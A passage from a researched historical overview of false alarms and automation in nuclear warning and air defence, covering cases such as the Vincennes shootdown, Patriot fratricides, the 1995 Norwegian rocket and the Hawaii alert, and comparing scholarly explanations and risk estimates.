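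Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, had trouble saying whether launch on warning already existed or was only a threat. The procedures were secret, and Johnson did not plan to call officers to testify about them. One judge asked whether a president facing foreign bombers over American soil would have to wait for Congress before sending up fighters. Penrose said no. The example was awkward for Johnson because his first argument seemed to require a vote before any response. His argument about computers was better, but it depended on showing that the president's decision would be a formality.

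According to Borning, another of Johnson's suits was before the district court by 1987. In 1988 a Californian's challenge to launch on warning came before the appeals court, and Judge Beezer wrote the court's opinion. Johnson never obtained his declaration, and the policy remained in place.

### An attempt to replan a nuclear war by computer

In the late 1980s DARPA also sponsored the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which was to use artificial intelligence to revise nuclear war plans quickly. American planners still needed many months to rewrite their main plan, while the Soviet Union was putting long-range missiles on trucks that could drive away from any position the planners had targeted.

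The Reagan administration had wanted more flexibility for some years. A guidance document leaked in 1982, which Borning quoted, called for command systems that could "execute ad hoc plans, even subsequent to repeated attacks". The experiment's software was meant to turn fresh reconnaissance into new targets for bomber crews, and to keep producing plans after an attack. The software was a decision aid, since people would still have ordered and flown the missions.

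Little is public about its methods. The software probably combined the rule-based programs of the time with networks of computers that could share the work if some were lost. Borning had already pointed out, when discussing the battle management system in Strategic Computing, that rule-based programs would probably give useful answers only in situations that the people who wrote their rules had foreseen.

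The program would also have depended on good data. An order for all-out retaliation needs only a "yes" with codes to authenticate it, but a plan revised during a war needs reports of what has been destroyed and where the enemy has moved. Borning doubted that the communications needed to carry those reports would survive. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear test over the Pacific in 1962 had made streetlights fail in Hawaii, 800 miles away, and modern computer chips are far more sensitive to such a pulse than streetlights are.

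Planners do not seem to have used any system from the experiment in service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* reported that much of the Air Force's work on artificial intelligence and distributed command was still in the laboratory or on test equipment, though commanders promised "absolutely amazing" demonstrations within a few years. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, before any crisis had tested the idea.

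## 1988 to 2018: automated air defence, a research rocket and the Year 2000 problem

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, so analysts have no such case to study. They have turned instead to air defence, where crews also rely on radars and computers, have minutes to decide, and have sometimes fired at the wrong aircraft.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used.

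Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. Aegis recorded an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off to 13,500 feet, flew at about 380 knots near the end, and answered the ship's automatic queries only with a civilian code. Several crew members remembered a fighter descending towards them at about 450 knots.

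The mistake began with those queries. Most aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal with a code of its own, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). One operator pointed a separate query device at the airfield as the airliner took off. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Layers of air over the Gulf were carrying signals unusually far that day, and a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas probably answered. The operator saw a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14. A colleague then labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, so the screens now showed a person's guess.

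Those screens could not show altitude, so an officer had to read figures on a smaller display to learn whether the aircraft was climbing. In the last minute a petty officer reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. His own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air defence had the same figures in front of him but did not check them. He testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

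A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer was already certain that he faced an F-14 and had unconsciously altered the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation: the petty officer may have called out the distance, which was falling from 15 miles to nine, and his listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitude in thousands of feet.

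Thirty years later Samuel Cox (2018), head of the Navy's history office, gave a different account in *The Fog of War*. Aegis had first labelled the airliner track 4474 and then changed it to 4131. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about 4474, the crew correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots, but by then the number belonged to an American jet approaching its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. Fogarty's timeline partly supports this, because at about that time an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. But Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link, and one misleading answer would not explain why the petty officer kept reporting a descent. The confusion over track numbers and the petty officer's mistaken reports may both have contributed.

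An officer on the Vincennes called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, Commander David Carlson correctly concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had a better picture.

The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July holiday weekend. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles that the ship's crew did not stop, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then told its captains that they need not wait to be shot at, which made a false alarm more dangerous. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio. Of these, 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were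 airliners, even though more than 1,700 commercial flights a week passed through the airspace that controllers in Oman handled.

Fogarty recommended no punishment and found that Rogers had acted prudently given what he had been told. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system. Two senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft at that distance could still have attacked.

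Crowe had told the public that the airliner was diving outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* described how Fogarty's findings contradicted him. The published version of the inquiry left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters to pursue the gunboats, as Cox confirms. Fogarty proposed that designers consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the query device follow the selected aircraft.

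### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot

In the Iraq war of 2003, by contrast, the Patriot system misidentified aircraft and its crews accepted the identifications. Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must approve each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq had, so a Tornado descending to land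 matched them. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably lost power without alerting the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising threats more than false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

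US Central Command explained the same event more narrowly. It blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew that fired had followed the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from a Pentagon news service. The British explanation is more useful, because transponders will sometimes fail and the other safeguards should have allowed for that.

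John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, described the next incident in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. In early April a command post picked up a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot.

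The standby rule was supposed to keep a human in the loop, but it turned a routine order to prepare into permission to fire. It also did not correct the false track. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. They were using the same type of radar and software, and interference could mislead more than one of them, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

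The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, all probably with success, and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two mistaken shootdowns therefore amount to about one for every 20,000 flights, which sounds like an excellent record. But if the nine missiles and two aircraft are counted together, the share of targets that were friendly is

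$$\frac{2}{9+2}\approx 18\%$$

These figures from a real war show the same effect of rare attacks as the invented example of the warning sensor. The Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The Board also wanted operators to have more control over what the air defence system did.

An engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, the missile defence that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to protect its nuclear missile silos. Safeguard would have intercepted nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft and a mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with the attack itself. Patriot operated lower, among airliners and allied aircraft. The Army at first advised against using automatic mode, but came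 to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. A member of the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted in it everything that went wrong in 2003. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even with someone at the controls. Hawley had worked on Patriot for decades and was defending his own earlier advice, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both support his point about training.

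An Army briefing recommended manual operation, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific permission. This reduced the risk of another false shot, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could obtain permission, so the rule also increased the risk of failing to stop a real attack. No more Iraqi missiles came. The problem has continued beyond the early versions of both systems. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many faults, some of them systemic.

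### How far the comparison with nuclear warning goes

Rogers had less than five minutes between learning of the aircraft and firing, about as long as Brzezinski expected a president to have. Like a president, he depended on his staff, who had reached a conclusion before checking it. Harold Brown had told the public in 1980 that people would catch computers' errors. On the Vincennes, the crew introduced the error even though the computer had the correct figures. The Patriot crews approved or triggered shots at targets that the computer had misidentified. A person in the decision chain therefore helps only if they have some reason and some means to doubt what everyone else believes.

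The comparison fails because air-defence crews and nuclear warning officers had different authority. An air-defence crew could fire by itself or after one radio call to a superior. According to Hawley, a Patriot operator could abort a missile in flight, but nobody stopped the missiles that hit the Tornado and the F/A-18. Warning officers at NORAD or Serpukhov-15 could only report, and other people would have checked the report before any launch.

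The crews also had much less reason to wait than a president with submarines at sea, who can absorb a first strike and still retaliate. A single aircraft or missile can sink a ship or destroy a battery, so the crews could not reason, as Stanislav Petrov did, that five missiles were too few to be an attack. Air-defence crews must also sort through thousands of ordinary flights, whereas long-range missile launches are rare and mostly come from known places.

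The shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 all happened during fighting. This makes them weak evidence about a false nuclear alarm in a time of calm, when officers start out sceptical, but better evidence about an alarm during a war between nuclear powers.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off north-western Norway, to study the northern lights. They had notified some 30 countries in advance, including Russia. The Russian Foreign Ministry received the notice but did not pass it to the General Staff, so the radar crews did not know about the launch. An unnamed Russian general later told the press that the notice had asked for seafarers to be informed, and that officials had taken this literally and told only sailors.

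Scientists had fired many rockets from Andøya, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than usual. Forden and colleagues worked out why a Russian radar could have mistaken it for a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third burned out below the radar's horizon, then coasted into view about as far behind the fourth as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the rest of the missile. The fourth stage matched the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the moment a Trident would. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm at this pattern.

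The single rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion at high altitude there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would begin with many missiles did not apply here, because this kind of attack might begin with one.

The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated, apparently for the first time in a real alert. The briefcase is a communications terminal that connects the president with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and he can use it to authorise a launch. Activating it lets them confer but does not launch any weapons. Russian officers tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, then ended the alert. The rocket came down near Spitsbergen, far to the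 north, 24 minutes after launch.

Many later accounts rank the incident among the closest approaches to nuclear war, and some add that Russian submarine crews were ordered to prepare for retaliation. Forden and colleagues, writing five years later, were more careful and said that nobody outside knew what had happened in the Russian command beyond Yeltsin's direct involvement. The day after the incident, Yeltsin announced that he had used the briefcase, and some Russians suspected that he wanted to draw attention away from the war in Chechnya. Russian experts resented Western alarm and argued that the episode had proved their system worked.

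The experts have a good case about that morning. Relations with the United States were fairly calm, so an attack was very unlikely to begin with. Russia also had a full set of Oko satellites watching the American missile fields, and they detected no launches. If the rocket had been the start of a large attack, land-based missiles should have followed it.

But the satellites were not watching the oceans. The lack of a satellite warning ruled out an attack by land-based missiles but gave almost no information about Tridents, which could have reached Moscow from the Atlantic less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them. Tridents from the Pacific could have arrived without any warning. The coverage that had reassured Yeltsin's officers also shrank soon afterwards. By 2000 Russia had lost an important radar in Latvia, and its remaining Oko satellites could watch the American missile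 fields for at most 17 hours a day. A Russian nuclear launch was unlikely in 1995, but if the same rocket had flown five years later, Russian officers would have had fewer ways to show that it was harmless.

The immediate failure was administrative, and better radar software might not have prevented it. The radar correctly detected a real rocket that resembled a missile, but another ministry had the information that would have explained it. After the incident, the governments involved revised their procedures for announcing launches.

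### The Year 2000 problem

Engineers had years to prepare for the next danger, because they knew its date. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. A program that subtracted 1999 from 2000 in this form would calculate

$$00-99=-99$$

years instead of one. A warning computer that compares the times of successive radar readings might then reject new data as a century old, or calculate nonsense from them.

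Few experts expected missiles to launch themselves. The greater worry was that screens would go blank or show false data, especially in Russia, which had started its repairs late and had little money for them. An officer facing a blank screen would have to decide whether a bug or an attack had caused it. Duty officers at Strategic Air Command faced a similar decision when their lines went dead in 1961.

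The Pentagon spent about $3.6 billion on the Year 2000 problem across all its computers. Programmers searched old software for dates, then repaired or replaced it. Staff at the warning and nuclear commands tested whole chains of systems, as well as single machines, by setting clocks forward and running simulated attacks across midnight on 31 December. Fixing faults in advance was unusual in nuclear warning, where engineers had mostly made repairs after an alarm revealed a fault.

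The United States and Russia also prepared for the repairs to fail. At their summit in September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share warning data, and the Americans proposed a permanent joint centre. Russia suspended the talks in 1999 over NATO's war in Kosovo but returned in time to join a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. From late December until mid-January, Russian and American officers there monitored American data on missile launches together around the clock, with telephone lines to their commands. If a screen in Moscow had gone blank or shown an attack, a Russian officer in Colorado could have told Moscow what American sensors were detecting.

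They did see launches on New Year's Eve, but these were short-range missiles Russia fired at Chechnya. The warning systems on both sides kept working. In the most serious American failure, a ground station could not process pictures from spy satellites for several hours. According to press reports at the time, one of the Year 2000 repairs had caused the failure, which illustrates Borning's warning that corrections introduce new errors.

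Because so little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. Russia did much less to prepare than the United States and also avoided serious trouble, which suggests that some of the fears were excessive. But nobody ran the unrepaired American software when the date changed, so nobody can say how many of its faults would have mattered.

In June 2000 Clinton and the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Negotiators could not agree on whether Russia would tax the American equipment or who would be liable for damage, and a dispute over American missile defences worsened relations between the two countries. Later attempts to revive the plan failed, and Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 ended most military cooperation. Forden and colleagues had already found Russian officials ambivalent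 early in 2000. Some suspected that the Americans would use the centre to study the weaknesses of Russia's warning system while doing little to repair them.

The idea itself also had a flaw, because a government planning a surprise attack would have every reason to send the other side reassuring data. Officers at the proposed centre would have been able to look at each other's screens to reduce this suspicion, but the data would still have come from the possible attacker, and it would have been least believable in a crisis. Russia could rely more safely on its own sensors. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost the United States about $200 million to launch seven Russian satellites that were finished but still on the ground. Russian experts suggested putting video cameras at each side's missile fields, which would have shown directly that the silos were closed but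 could not have covered submarines.

### Fifty missiles out of contact, and the Hawaii alert

On 23 October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force, for most of an hour. Five underground launch centres shared control of the missiles, so any of them could take over if another failed. A computer in one centre began sending signals out of turn and disrupted the network for all five. Investigators traced the fault to a circuit card that a maintenance crew had installed badly. Some officers had feared a cyberattack, but there was no sign of one, and the Air Force said that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles. The failure threatened the "always" half of always/never. It was another common-cause failure, since the five centres backed one another up but relied on the same network.

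The false alarm in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 happened outside the nuclear command system. North Korea had been testing long-range missiles and exchanging threats with the United States, and the state's emergency agency had begun to rehearse for an attack. During a shift change that morning, a supervisor telephoned the warning staff, posing as an officer of the US Pacific Command. The message began and ended with "Exercise, exercise, exercise", but the supervisor departed from the script by adding, "This is not a drill."

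One employee chose "missile alert" instead of "test missile alert" on a computer menu and clicked through a confirmation screen. At 8:08, phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended "This is not a drill."

Officials first explained this as a wrong click, and many people blamed the menu. The menu was poorly designed, with the real alert and the test next to each other under similar names. But the employee later said he had believed the attack was real and had meant to send the alert. He said he had not heard the word "exercise" because a colleague switched on the speakerphone partway through the call. If so, a clearer menu would not have stopped him, and the confirmation screen did not stop him because he was only confirming a choice he meant to make. Requiring a colleague's approval might have stopped him, because the five others on duty had all recognised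 the drill.

The military knew within two minutes that nothing had been launched. The state cancelled the alert at 8:13, but this only kept it from reaching more phones. Nobody had prepared a message to correct a false alarm, and officials thought they needed federal permission to send one. They began posting corrections on social media at 8:20, but the governor was delayed because he had forgotten his Twitter login. The correction reached phones at 8:45, about 38 minutes after the alert, whereas a real missile would have landed within 12 to 15 minutes of a warning.

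In a later survey, 28% of respondents said they had at first believed the alert, 27% said they had not, and the rest said they had been unsure. Some of the doubters had noticed that the sirens were silent and the television schedule was mostly normal. Looking for independent confirmation was sensible, but the sirens were an unreliable check because a few on Oahu did sound. The agency later required two people to approve an alert and prepared a cancellation message that staff could send immediately.

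## How scholars have explained the near misses, from 1983 on

After the Hawaii alert, the state's emergency agency added safeguards, as NORAD had done in 1980. Scholars have disagreed since the early 1980s about how much protection such safeguards give. Some think false alarms have stayed harmless because the layers of checks work. Others think the checks have gaps that would have shown under worse conditions, or that some near misses ended safely by luck.

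### Alerts that provoke alerts

Paul Bracken, the political scientist whose Suez example Borning borrowed, published *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* in 1983. He argued that in a crisis the American and Soviet command systems would behave like a single system, because each side watched the other's forces through sensors and had standing instructions for reacting. He compared this with 1914, when one European army's mobilisation set off the next.

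An essay from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes how a false alarm could start a chain of reactions. One side raises its readiness while it checks the alarm, the other side responds, and the response seems to confirm the alarm. Even if every sensor works, the second one doesn't provide independent confirmation, because it is detecting a reaction that the false alarm caused.

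Bracken concluded that during a full alert, many commanders would have both weapons and the practical means to fire them. The president's role would then be more to restrain them than to order a launch.

In no recorded case have American and Soviet alerts driven each other all the way to war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces stayed on heightened alert for 30 days and Soviet forces for almost as long, according to dates in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. But commanders in 1962 could not watch each other's bases minute by minute, so the crisis was only a weak test of Bracken's argument. In June 1980 the Pentagon detected no Soviet reaction to the American bombers, and in November 1983 General Perroots advised against responding to a Soviet alert. The mechanism is plausible, but its strength is unknown.

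### Normal accidents and the organisations that have them

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their staff are. He called these "normal accidents". They may be rare, but they result from the way the system is built.

Perrow blamed the combination of complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so fast that nobody has time to step in. Perrow explained in *Accidents, Normal* that an assembly line is not complex in this sense, because a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with distant parts. His chart of industries puts nuclear weapons accidents near nuclear power plants, in the corner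 for systems with both properties.

On this view, extra safeguards can make matters worse, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. A better remedy is to add slack. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft apart with separation rules and narrow routes. In nuclear command, slack means time to decide, and a government has more of it if it can survive an attack and still retaliate.

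Perrow seems to have been less worried about missile warning than his chart suggests. He used the warning system, with its independent confirmation, as an example of useful redundancy, according to a programmer's notes on his book that iang (2004) shared in the blog post *Normal Accident Theory*.

Scott Sagan was more pessimistic. In *The Limits of Safety* he chose a hard test of Perrow's theory, because few organisations had spent more on safety than the American nuclear forces. He still found a long list of dangerous incidents, many of them from the Cuban missile crisis.

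One near miss began around midnight on 25 October 1962, when a guard at the SAGE centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The figure was a bear, but the alarm also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

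The sabotage alarm, itself a safeguard, nearly caused the launch of nuclear-armed aircraft. Sagan thought organisations learn badly from such episodes because the people who report them have careers and budgets to protect. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, officials blamed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 on a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape, when the alarms pointed to deeper faults in the design of the command system. Officials also persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

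Sagan added that the same alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet submarine launches of March 1980 came only eleven weeks before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, officers would have had a real satellite detection as well as the false display.

### How launch planning weakened the checks

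Bruce Blair blamed war planning. According to the National Security Archive, he thought that safeguards weakened after the option to launch under attack became established in the late 1970s. Earlier plans had relied more on confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

Barrett and colleagues quote his account of how NORAD decided what to report. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the general assessment of whether an attack was likely. If any two were positive, a report of "high confidence" was justified. In a crisis, intelligence would already count as positive, so a false alarm from one sensor would be enough to justify that report.

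In the earlier example with invented numbers, an alarm from one sensor during the crisis meant a 27% chance of attack, and alarms from two independent sensors meant a 99% chance. Under this rule, NORAD would have reported high confidence in both cases. A president who heard that phrase could not have known whether an attack was almost certain or rather unlikely.

Blair also found that NORAD worried about saboteurs and jamming, and that in a nuclear crisis it would have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. If a radar had failed without explanation during a crisis, NORAD could therefore have issued a high-confidence warning even though no sensor had detected a missile. A line failure like the one in 1961, during the Berlin crisis, would have met both conditions.

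Outsiders cannot verify these procedures, which remain secret, but Blair's account is more specific than Perrow's theory about when the independent check disappears. Blair argues that this happens in a crisis, when a mistake would matter most. He was still making the argument in 2015, in an article that Hot Air reposted in *Could U.S.-Russia tensions go nuclear?* (2015). He wrote that leaders in a crisis would be more ready to believe a warning, and that Russia had by then lost its early-warning satellites.

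### Whose doubts counted

Historians have asked why governments accepted computer risks that engineers had noticed early. In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards argued that SAGE mattered more as a promise than as a defence, and that it encouraged American leaders to see the world as a closed system they could watch and control from a room full of screens. Les Earnest's complaint that the engineers "kept up the myth" fits this argument well.

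Rebecca Slayton, in *Arguments that Count* (2013), examined which experts could influence debate about missile defence. Physicists who advised the government in the 1950s and 1960s could put numbers on radar range, blast and decoys. Programmers knew from experience that large software projects went wrong, but they had no comparable calculations. Advisers therefore tended to treat software as a detail to settle later. Computer scientists gained authority as their field developed its own methods and evidence. Garwin's dispute with Borning shows the same imbalance between a calculated risk and failures nobody had yet imagined.

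Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, questions histories that treat SAGE as a rational answer to Soviet bombers. In the late 1950s the Air Force began developing nearly two dozen command and control systems, most of them descended from SAGE. Volmar explains this with the "garbage can" theory from organisational sociology, which holds that organisations often have solutions at hand and attach them to whatever problems come along. The theory would help explain why NORAD later had to run a warning system on computers meant for batch jobs.

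This work explains why officials overlooked certain dangers. It cannot show how near any alarm came to causing a war.

### The case that the layers worked

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley instead studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and asked what these had in common. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the conditions that such theorists name: leaders put safety first, several independent channels can each do the job, the people closest to a problem have the authority to respond, staff train and operate continuously, and the organisation learns from its accidents and near misses.

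NORAD met several of these conditions. Officers at the four command posts held about 3,850 display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about seven a day, which gave them extensive practice at recognising harmless signals. They could also check independent sensors, and their leaders clearly cared about safety.

Hart and Goldwater took much the same view of the June 1980 false alarms, writing that "the total system worked properly" because people had corrected the machines' mistakes.

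The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, extended this judgement to the whole nuclear age. He examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been careful and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". He rejected the idea that luck had saved the world. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, also objected to nuclear alarmism and wrote that there had arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

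Their main argument is sound. An accidental war would require a series of failures, and in the known American alarms the series stopped early. NORAD never called a Missile Attack Conference, which brings in the president. The alarm over a Norwegian rocket in 1995 did reach the Russian president, but officers ended it in about ten minutes. Writers who say every computer fault nearly caused a nuclear war leave out most of the other failures that would have had to follow.

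Chatham House reads the same decades as a series of disturbing close calls. Weiner (2023) criticises treating these stories as proof that deterrence fails "safe" because calm judgment and technical safeguards always prevail. The alternative is that the good outcomes were coincidental. Weiner has identified a real weakness in the optimists' reasoning, because if every caught error counts as a success, any record short of war supports the system. Normal accident theory has a similar weakness, since it doesn't specify when an accident will happen and so can't be refuted by any number of years without one.

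The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson raise a different objection in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), arguing that the Berkeley findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Carrier crews land aircraft every day and can learn from small mistakes, but warning officers get no such practice with the most serious alarms, as Borning had pointed out.

The optimists can also judge only the incidents they know about. The Moorestown alarm of 1962 stayed almost unknown for three decades, and Soviet and Chinese records are mostly closed. NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues.

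### June 1980 as a test

The alarm of 3 June 1980 is a good case for comparing these explanations because it is unusually well documented and the theories predict different things.

| | High-reliability theorists would expect | Perrow and Sagan would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | An ordinary breakdown in one part | Small faults that interact, perhaps inside a safeguard | A chip failed in the messages that checked the lines, and those messages looked like attack warnings |
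| Detection | Independent channels quickly expose the error | Channels share a hidden fault | The sensors showed nothing, and officers distrusted the data within minutes |
| Response | Staff closest to the problem stop the alarm | Procedures continue after the reason for them has gone | NORAD judged the data false at 2:40 a.m., but the conference went up a level at 2:49 |
| Learning | The organisation studies the fault and removes it | It blames one part, and trouble returns | The fault came back on 6 June, and lasting repairs followed within months |

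The detection of the error supports the high-reliability theorists, because officers used the unaffected satellites and radars to expose it.

The origin of the fault supports Perrow and Sagan. The chip alone would have done little harm. The bomber force started its engines because the fault combined with the message format, NORAD's inability to see its own output and SAC's standing orders.

The response is the most awkward part for the optimists, because the officers had the right answer long before their procedures let them act on it. According to NORAD's own chronology, prepared that July, NORAD reported "all clear" at 2:28, three minutes after the first false display, judged the information false at 2:40, and gave a formal "no" at 2:54. Hart and Goldwater write that a display conference ends when NORAD's commander decides whether there is a threat, yet this one led to a Threat Assessment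 Conference. The senators' explanation, that the duty officer mainly wanted to inform everybody, is generous.

The evidence of learning is mixed. Sagan's argument would suggest that officials would blame only a component, but the Pentagon named "faulty message design" as well as the chip, according to the National Security Archive. The official explanation is still incomplete, because changing zeros to twos can't produce the 9,000 missiles that appeared at the reserve centre in Maryland on 28 May, or the six at the Pentagon on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater record in their appendix that engineers later checked more than 3,000 wires in NORAD's system and corrected wiring errors as well.

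Tertrais's conclusion holds for this alarm, since nobody came close to ordering a launch. Sagan better explains why the false alarm lasted 32 minutes even though NORAD had dismissed it in three.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, made the best-known early estimate of the risk from false alarms. They thought both superpowers would feel forced to adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's published figures, they concluded that there was about an even chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis.

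In this kind of model, false alarms arrive at random, and an alarm is dangerous only if officers cannot explain it before the decision time runs out. Let *N* be the number of alarms during the crisis, *w* the decision time and *y* the average time needed to explain an alarm. If the times vary in the simplest random way, the chance that at least one alarm outlasts the decision time is

$$1-e^{-N e^{-w/y}}$$

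From 1977 to 1983 NORAD held between 43 and 255 of the more serious display conferences a year. At the highest rate, there would be 21 alarms in a 30-day crisis. If officers needed two minutes on average to explain an alarm and had just under seven (both figures are invented), about one alarm in 30 would still be unexplained at the deadline. The chance of at least one such alarm during the crisis would be 50% at the highest yearly rate and 11% at the lowest. If officers had twice as long to decide, the chance at the highest rate would be about 2%. The result depends far more on decision time than on the number of alarms.

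The 50% applies only if there is a long crisis and both sides have adopted launch on warning, though people who quote it sometimes treat it as the chance of war. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often such crises occur.

Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of a launch by mistake using a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of events lead to a disaster. In their tree, a mistaken launch requires a false alarm that is escalated to a conference with the leader, followed by a decision to fire. They put the yearly chance of an American-Russian crisis between zero and 6%, most likely 2%, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. A computer then drew values from these ranges 10,000 times. They modeled two versions, one in which leaders might launch by mistake at any time and another in which they might do so only during a crisis.

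| Yearly chance of launch on a false alarm | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range containing 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
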